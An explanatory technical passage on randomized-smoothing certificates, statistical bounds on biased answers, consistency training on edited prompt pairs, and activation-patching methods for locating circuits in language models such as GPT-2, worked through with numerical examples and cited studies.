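The method builds a new classifier from an existing one, f. It makes many copies of the input x, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each number in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, all the noisy copies move by the same distance. The guarantee comes from calculating how far p could fall as a result.

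In the worst case, f gives the winning answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share p of the cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move it is closer by r, and the share on the near side becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

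The share stays above one half, so the winning answer can't change, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At worst, moving the input by 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 lowers the share to 50%.

The radius can be larger if the wrong answers are divided among several classes. If the runner-up's share is q, *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the radius as (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.03, the radius is 0.79. The simpler formula assumes that the runner-up receives all of the remaining share, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. Adding more noise does not always enlarge the radius, because a larger σ usually lowers p.

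In practice, p has to be estimated. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the winning answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87. Using this lower bound instead of 0.9 shrinks the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and that the procedure may not produce one at all.

Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On 49% of images, its answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the pixel values with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a typical input has about 150,000 of them. A change of length 0.5 could alter one value by half its range, or every value by about 0.0013.

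The method transfers poorly to text because words have no comparable scale. Adding "not" to an instruction is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. An experimenter can add noise to the token vectors, but the guarantee then covers a region of vectors, most of which don't correspond to any text. Other versions delete or replace random words and guarantee that the answer stays the same when up to a certain number of words change, but this doesn't separate harmless edits from ones that should change the answer.

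Smoothing also needs a set of possible answers to vote on, which open-ended replies don't provide. And the guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, not the original model. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) rejects the method for language models partly for this reason and partly because running the smoothed system takes orders of magnitude more computation.

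### Limits on the rate of biased answers

A more modest guarantee bounds how often a model fails on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to bias. They started with a set of prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, such as women or men. They added the same randomly chosen opening text to every prompt and used an automatic detector to judge whether the replies differed in a biased way. They repeated this with new random openings and counted how often the detector found no bias.

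Because the draws are independent, a standard method called the Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into upper and lower limits on the true rate. Suppose all 50 draws are free of detected bias. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which 50 successes in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.929

The model could therefore still give biased answers to about 7% of such sets. With 500 clean draws, the figure would be about 0.7%.

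The method works on commercial models because it needs only prompts and replies. But it bounds only the average rate of bias across openings, so a particular opening could always produce bias even if 500 randomly drawn ones produce none. The bound also applies only to the chosen distribution of openings. Chaudhary and colleagues used random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to get round safety training), and slightly altered versions of a jailbreak's vectors. The openings derived from jailbreaks were especially effective at bringing out biased replies, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

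The detector matters just as much. If it misses a fifth of biased replies, a model that gives biased replies 10% of the time will appear to do so 8% of the time, and more draws will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Chaudhary and colleagues let the user choose the detector because notions of bias differ between settings. Two certificates are therefore comparable only if they use the same detector and the same distribution of prompts.

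### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also use input pairs to make a model less sensitive to an irrelevant edit. The simplest way is to train on both versions with the same correct answer. A developer can also add a penalty for any difference between the outputs:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between o(x) and o(x′)

The number λ sets the weight of consistency relative to the model's other objectives. For a yes-or-no classifier, the difference might be the gap between two probabilities. It is harder to define for open-ended replies, because two good answers may share few words.

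In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in reinforcement learning. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the reply. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pairs where it shouldn't. During training, a reward model scored several replies to each prompt.

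Training without a penalty made replies more helpful but also more biased. One cause was the reward model, which scored identical replies slightly higher when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. Ordinary training compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt, so it does not detect differences between the two versions of a prompt.

Average rewards for the different versions can't be compared directly because the scores have no common scale. Suppose replies average 5.0 when the prompt mentions a woman and 5.6 when it mentions a man. The men may be getting better replies, or the reward model may add 0.6 whenever the prompt mentions a man. Demir and colleagues therefore take the replies written for men, change the gendered words, and score them under the woman's prompt. If these replies also average 5.0, the two sets are equally good by the reward model's standard.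 If they average 5.4, the model being trained is giving men better replies, and training penalises the 0.4 difference.

This method scored highest for consistency on open-ended replies, as judged by three other language models. Penalising differences in next-token probabilities worked well on tests with fixed answers but much less well on open-ended replies. The replies began alike and then diverged, often with short remarks about race or gender inserted. A developer who checked only yes-or-no decisions would have overestimated how well the penalty worked.

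The methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. The model was more consistent before reinforcement learning, but it was also much less helpful then. The results come from one small model and two kinds of edit, so it is unclear how much the methods would help larger models.

Training for consistency can also do harm if it covers pairs that should get different replies, such as medical questions where the patient's sex matters. Demir and colleagues trained on both kinds of pair but applied the penalty only where the difference was irrelevant, and the quality of replies to the other pairs held up. Sorting the pairs is partly a value judgement, and they call their labels contestable. The developer also has to reserve some kinds of edit for testing, because a model that has learned to ignore one list of edits may still respond to others.

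## Changing activations to find which parts carry an effect

Input pairs can show that changing the input alters the answer, but not which parts of the model carry that effect. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching, in which they run the model on both inputs and copy activations from one run into the other, usually one component at a time.

### The patching procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with the two landmarks from earlier. The clean input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in", which should give "Rome". The experimenter then takes these steps:

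1. Run the clean input and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted input and record the logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value, and record the new logit difference.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token position of interest.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean input, −5 on the corrupted input and −2 after a patch. The patch has restored this share of the gap:

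(−2 − (−5)) / (4 − (−5)) = 3/9 ≈ 0.33

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value can be negative if the component works against the clean answer.

The experimenter knows some of the results in advance and can use them to check the code. At the first token, "The", both runs have identical activations because the inputs haven't yet diverged, so patching there must have no effect. Patching the residual stream after the last layer at the last token must restore the clean result exactly, because the model computes the next token's logits from that activation alone.

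The two inputs also have to line up token by token. In the patch from the first section, Lincroft and colleagues matched "Tower" with the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum". That patch shows that the output can depend on the state at one layer and position. As they note, it doesn't show that the model stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for other prompts. To test those claims, researchers need the full sweep over many input pairs.

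Patching the residual stream at a position helps locate information, because the stream holds everything the model has computed there so far. Patching the output of a single attention head or MLP layer tests what that component adds.

### What to put in a component's place

The patch above uses a value from another input, but the replacement can also be zero, an average or a value from a noisy input. Suppose a component outputs 6 on the clean input and 4 on the corrupted one, with an average of 5 over similar prompts, and later layers respond to how far the output is from 5. Replacing the component's value in the clean run would have these effects:

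| Replacement | New value | Distance from 5 | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | Nothing |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Everything, including the constant part that later layers expect |
| Average | 5 | 0 | Whatever varies among the averaged prompts |
| Value from the corrupted input | 4 | −1 | Only what differs between the two inputs |
| Value from a noisy input | Varies | Varies | Whatever the noise happens to disturb |

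Setting a component's activations to zero can disrupt a model more than losing the component's information alone would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and replaced activations with averages instead.

The average that replaces an activation has to come from suitable prompts. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. Averaging over these sentences would remove the particular names but keep the information that a name is repeated, which they also wanted to remove. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each sentence template so that the replacement kept the grammatical role of each word.

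Corrupting a prompt with noise doesn't require a second prompt, but it can change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda tested where GPT-2 XL processes facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the landmark's name with noise, patching the MLP layers showed a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak was no longer prominent. They suspect that noise produces off-distribution states (covered in the next section), and they recommend swaps wherever suitable ones exist. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swaps gave the sharper peak, so they don't conclude that noise always exaggerates.

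### Four runs and what they measure

The patching procedure restores one component in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse and corrupt one component in a clean run. Ferrando and colleagues call these two directions denoising and noising, although neither has to involve random noise. With the two unpatched runs, this gives four results. Here is an example:

| Input | Component's value | Logit difference |
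|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1.0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 2.5 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the effects as follows:

total effect = 3.0 − 0 = 3.0

pure indirect effect = 1.0 − 0 = 1.0

natural indirect effect = 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5

interaction = 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5

The pure indirect effect is the gain from giving only the component its clean value. The natural indirect effect is the loss from giving only the component its corrupted value. The pure direct effect, from changing the input while the component keeps its corrupted value, is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. The total effect is the sum of the two pure effects and the interaction: 1.0 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. Authors name these quantities differently, and Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect here.

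The negative interaction means that the component contributes less when the rest of the model is processing the clean input, which suggests that other parts compensate for it. In the extreme case, either of two components can produce the full logit difference of 3.0 on its own. Restoring one then gives a pure indirect effect of 3.0, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces the full difference, so the interaction is −3.0. If the effect instead requires both components, restoring one has no effect and corrupting one removes the whole difference, so the interaction is +3.0. Testing in only one direction would miss the component in one of these two cases.

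### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

In one example, the prompt is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change:

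13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had when "man" replaced "nurse". They averaged the effect over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions.

The total effect measures the correct use of gendered words as well as bias. A model with no preference between "he" and "she" after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1 there. If its ratio after "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1, even though it would only be using "man" correctly. The indirect effects therefore show which parts carry gender information to the pronoun, whether that information is a stereotype or part of a word's meaning.

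The neurons with the largest effects were in the token vectors and the first layer. This is unsurprising because replacing the token vector of "nurse" with that of "man" is close to changing the word itself.

The results for attention heads were more informative. Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws on each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, partly because many of the others reduced the effect. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

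The sum of the heads' separate effects was also close to the effect of patching them all together, differing by between 0.7% and 11.3% across the models and datasets. The heads therefore seemed to work largely independently, but later studies of other tasks did not find this.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues tried to explain how a set of heads works together. They chose the indirect-object task, in which the model completes a sentence about one person giving something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

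Ordinary patching lets every later component respond to the edit, so it mixes a head's direct influence on the output with its influence through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated the two with path patching, which changes a head's output only where it feeds into chosen receivers. If the receiver is the final output scores, for example, the other heads keep their original values. The patched values came from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names.

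They started at the output and worked backwards:

- **Name Mover Heads** have the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". There are three, numbered by layer and position in the layer as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At the last token, "Mary" receives 59% of their attention on average, and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to.
- **S-Inhibition Heads**, four heads in layers 7 and 8, reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John". (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
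- **Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads** detect that "John" has appeared before, and the Induction Heads rely on **Previous Token Heads** to do so.
- **Negative Name Mover Heads**, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The heads that detect repetition mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, the logit difference fell less than 8% as far.

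The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers intact, so the 26 heads don't perform the task alone. The model failed when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

Wang and colleagues found the seventh group when they removed all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the Name Movers' role, an example of the self-repair discussed in the next section. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart.

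The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about John, which left "Mary" unrepeated, gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone probably did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

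Later tests on the same task show that the results depend heavily on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that a different name was repeated, then patched one head at a time and looked for heads with unusually large effects. Using the logit difference, they found only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, which are the names that the Name Movers copy, nearly every version of the method found all three.

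They also found that measuring probability can miss heads that work against the answer. After the first edit, "Mary" had a probability of 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They missed negative head 11.10 when they measured probability but detected it when they used the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

### Estimating effects with fewer runs

Patching each of GPT-2 small's heads separately takes 144 runs per input pair. Testing each connection between heads separately takes 9,504, because there are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and each gives 12 × 12 pairs of heads. This is practical in a model this small but quickly takes too much compute in larger ones.

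Gradients offer a cheap estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

According to Ferrando and colleagues, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every connection.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation changes. Suppose the output is zero while an activation e is below 4, and e − 4 above that. Changing e from 3 to 6 raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at e = 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the change and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 2. This requires a backward pass for every point.

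Another approach is to learn which components to keep. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a score. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep, moves the others towards their values on a second input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The final scores rank all the components. The method leads a public benchmark for locating circuits, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

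A higher score on that benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit describes the model more accurately. The score is an average, over circuits of different sizes, of how much of the model's logit difference the kept components restore. Components that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that their logit difference was often much larger than the model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a second measure, which counts how often the kept components still favour the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

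### When restoring and corrupting disagree

Researchers have often treated a component's patching score as its importance, whichever direction they used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the attention heads in several models by each of the two indirect effects:

| Task | Change to the input | Model | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word from singular to plural, or the reverse | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
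| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | Last two digits of the first year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

These correlations give equal weight to every head, including the many with effects near zero, so a low figure could reflect reshuffling among unimportant heads. But the most important heads change places too. These are the results for five heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, averaged over 1,000 input pairs with three unrelated names in the corrupted input:

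| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Natural indirect effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |

Restoring head 9.6 in the corrupted run has the second-largest effect. It adds an output that already favours "Mary", so the logit difference rises. Corrupting the head in the clean run also raises the logit difference slightly on average, so by this measure the head seems to harm performance.

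Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 4.11 show the opposite pattern. They help steer the Name Movers away from "John", but the corrupted sentence contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Restoring one of these heads can only redirect the Name Movers among three unrelated names, which barely affects the difference between "Mary" and "John". The same heads matter a great deal in the clean sentence, where the Name Movers can be steered towards "Mary".

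Ranking heads by the pure indirect effect, which leaves out the interaction, puts only one of the circuit's nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads in the top 26. The natural indirect effect puts all nine there, but it underrates heads whose function other heads can take over. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank 4–12 by the pure indirect effect and 15–128 by the natural indirect effect. Reporting both effects avoids having to choose between these errors, and requires only one extra patched run per component.

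### Why similar inputs keep the interaction small

The toy network from the first section, with e = 3x and o = 2e + x, shows where interactions come from. The clean input x = 2 gives an output of 14, and the corrupted input x = 1 gives 7. Restoring e in the corrupted run gives 13, and corrupting it in the clean run gives 8. Both indirect effects are 6, so there is no interaction, because the effects of e and x add.

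Now replace the second equation with o = e × x, so that the effect of e depends on x:

| Clean input | Total effect | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Interaction | Interaction as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| x = 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 5% |

The interaction here is the change in e times the change in x. When the inputs are ten times closer, both changes are ten times smaller, so the interaction is a hundred times smaller. The indirect effects shrink much less, so the interaction becomes a small part of them.

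Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers. The size of the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in what the residual stream carries past it, and the maximum curvature of the later computation, which measures how far that computation is from linear. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed only "she" to "he", found little difference between the two directions for attention heads.

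Similar inputs can also hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using three unrelated ones, the two rankings nearly agreed, but all four Induction Heads fell outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. A name is still repeated after a swap, so this pair of inputs is a poor test of the heads that detect repetition. Experimenters should therefore choose a pair that suits the mechanism they want to study, then measure the interaction.

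### Removing groups of heads

Interactions also occur between components that researchers remove together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small with their values from the sentences with three unrelated names:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 input pairs. If the effects added up, replacing all the heads would have lowered the logit difference by 6.19. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so removing them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1. The damage caused by removing a group is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the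 behaviour the group accounts for.

A single head's interaction also doesn't identify which other heads it depends on. Three of the four backup heads that resemble Name Movers had about the same effects whether or not the Name Movers were present, even though their negative interactions might suggest that they and the Name Movers compensate for each other. Head 11.2, another backup head, has an interaction close to zero, but removing the Name Movers changed its effect from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

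Researchers could find these relationships only by removing heads together. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already had a hypothesis about what the Name Movers did and removed all three at once.

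## Checking whether an internal result can be trusted

A patch can have a large, repeatable effect and still mislead researchers about how the unedited model works. The edit may create a state the model never reaches on its own, or change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Later components may hide the effect of removing an earlier one. An effect measured while everything else stays fixed may not hold once another component changes.

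### Off-distribution states

Combining two ordinary activations can produce an unusual one. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and all natural activations, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural range. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation from a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions to swap between runs.

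For each method, the researchers compared the edited activations with the natural ones that the edit was meant to imitate. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural activations. In Llama models, the distance for all three methods exceeded the baseline.

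This alone doesn't make a result wrong. If later layers use only the sum of two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless for claims about the output, though it could still mislead someone studying what each number does separately.

A change is harmful when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise:

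| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input + average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input + average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the average difference between the A and B activations changes both B answers to A. But for the first B input, the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations turns off unit 3 and returns the answer to B.

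The same edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which depends partly on a signal from elsewhere in the network. When the signal is 0.9, the edited network answers C, although no natural input would produce C at that signal strength.

The proposed remedy applies to methods that learn the edit, such as DAS. It adds a training penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without making the edits less accurate. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty used on its own lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned edits transferred better to new cases.

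A smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distance and testing each edit in several contexts.

### Dormant pathways

DAS finds a direction by copying the part of one run's activation that lies along a candidate direction into another run, and adjusting the direction until the copy produces the intended answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

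Their smallest example turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 2 × second number + third number

The output always equals x. The first number varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third both varies with x and affects the output.

Suppose we now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers. The two runs differ by 4 in the first number and 0 in the second, and the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch would produce the same output, but here the third number never changed.

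An MLP layer has many directions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Neuron activity along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore has no effect on the layer's output, though it may still vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task from the previous section. They trained DAS to find a direction that encodes the order of the two names, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

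| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of the direction that later computation uses | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that it does not use | 0% | 14% |

(In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so "uses" there refers only to the Name Movers' choice of where to attend.)

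The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the unused part, and patching the whole layer doesn't reproduce the effect at all. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through.

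Several developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that the next layer doesn't use, so most valid directions will include some of that variation. In the three-number example, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But when the developers removed the unused part of that number's direction, only 20% of the effect remained.

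That figure depends on how one applies the test. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length restores the full effect. But rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. The small example therefore can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three such components acting together would reliably change the answer. The typical logit difference is about 3.5, so a 47% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. This is a large shift, but it usually leaves the right name ahead, so the disagreement is partly about how large an effect has to be to count as a finding.

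Another criticism is that, in a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may simply force one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object results, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. Wu and colleagues obtained similar results on that task, getting the intended answer in about 4% of cases for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the dispute is about how to interpret the measurements.

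### Self-repair

In the previous section, later components hid the loss of the three Name Movers by compensating for it. This is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied it on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families.

They compared each attention head's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with a value from unrelated text. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. The replacement has a direct effect near zero, so

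self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded a head's direct effect, so the model did better without that head. Rushing and Nanda identified two partial explanations and concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

The first comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and if that grows by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

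Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They suggest either avoiding zero as a replacement value, because it changes the size of the residual stream most, or keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value during the edit.

The second explanation is that some neurons cancel part of an earlier head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible often differed between prompts, which makes this kind of repair hard to predict.

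Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation, similar to this second one. In their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed component, and removing it releases that opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues had models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families judge factual statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

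They then varied the core's activation on a scale they call the dose, λ:

activation = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

| Activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
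|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 (clean) | −1 (swapped) |
| 4 | 0 (neutral) | 0 (neutral) |
| 2 | −1 (swapped) | +1 (clean) |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting the neuron to zero is therefore not neutral. It pushes the signal beyond its swapped value on the true statement and doubles the original signal on the false one. Replacing activations with an average or a value from another prompt also changes them by different amounts on different statements, which could explain some of the variation in self-repair.

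To measure the response, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, including individual neurons and parts of attention heads. They fitted a straight line to each direction's contribution to the correct verdict:

contribution = own + γλ

For one neuron in Gemma, "own" was about −0.20 and γ about −0.65, so the neuron's contribution was about −0.85 in the clean model, −0.20 at the neutral dose and +0.45 after the swap. The line describes a gradual response to the core, and the neuron already responded this way in the unedited model. Someone who tested only the clean and swapped doses might think instead that the neuron had switched on to restore the answer.

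Ahmad and colleagues checked the lines by fitting them at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then testing them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence of a gradual response, though another smooth curve might fit equally well.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 directions. These directions respond to the core, but this result doesn't test whether each response is linear. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive in the other 16, which reinforce the core's signal.

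The evidence covers one task, one answer token and doses from −1 to +1, and the response levels off beyond that range. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they influence words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of the models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten indirect-object heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven acted as counterweights.

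Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their audit. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does. The results support existing opposition as one cause of self-repair, but they don't show that it explains all the variation Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text.

### Effects that do not carry over

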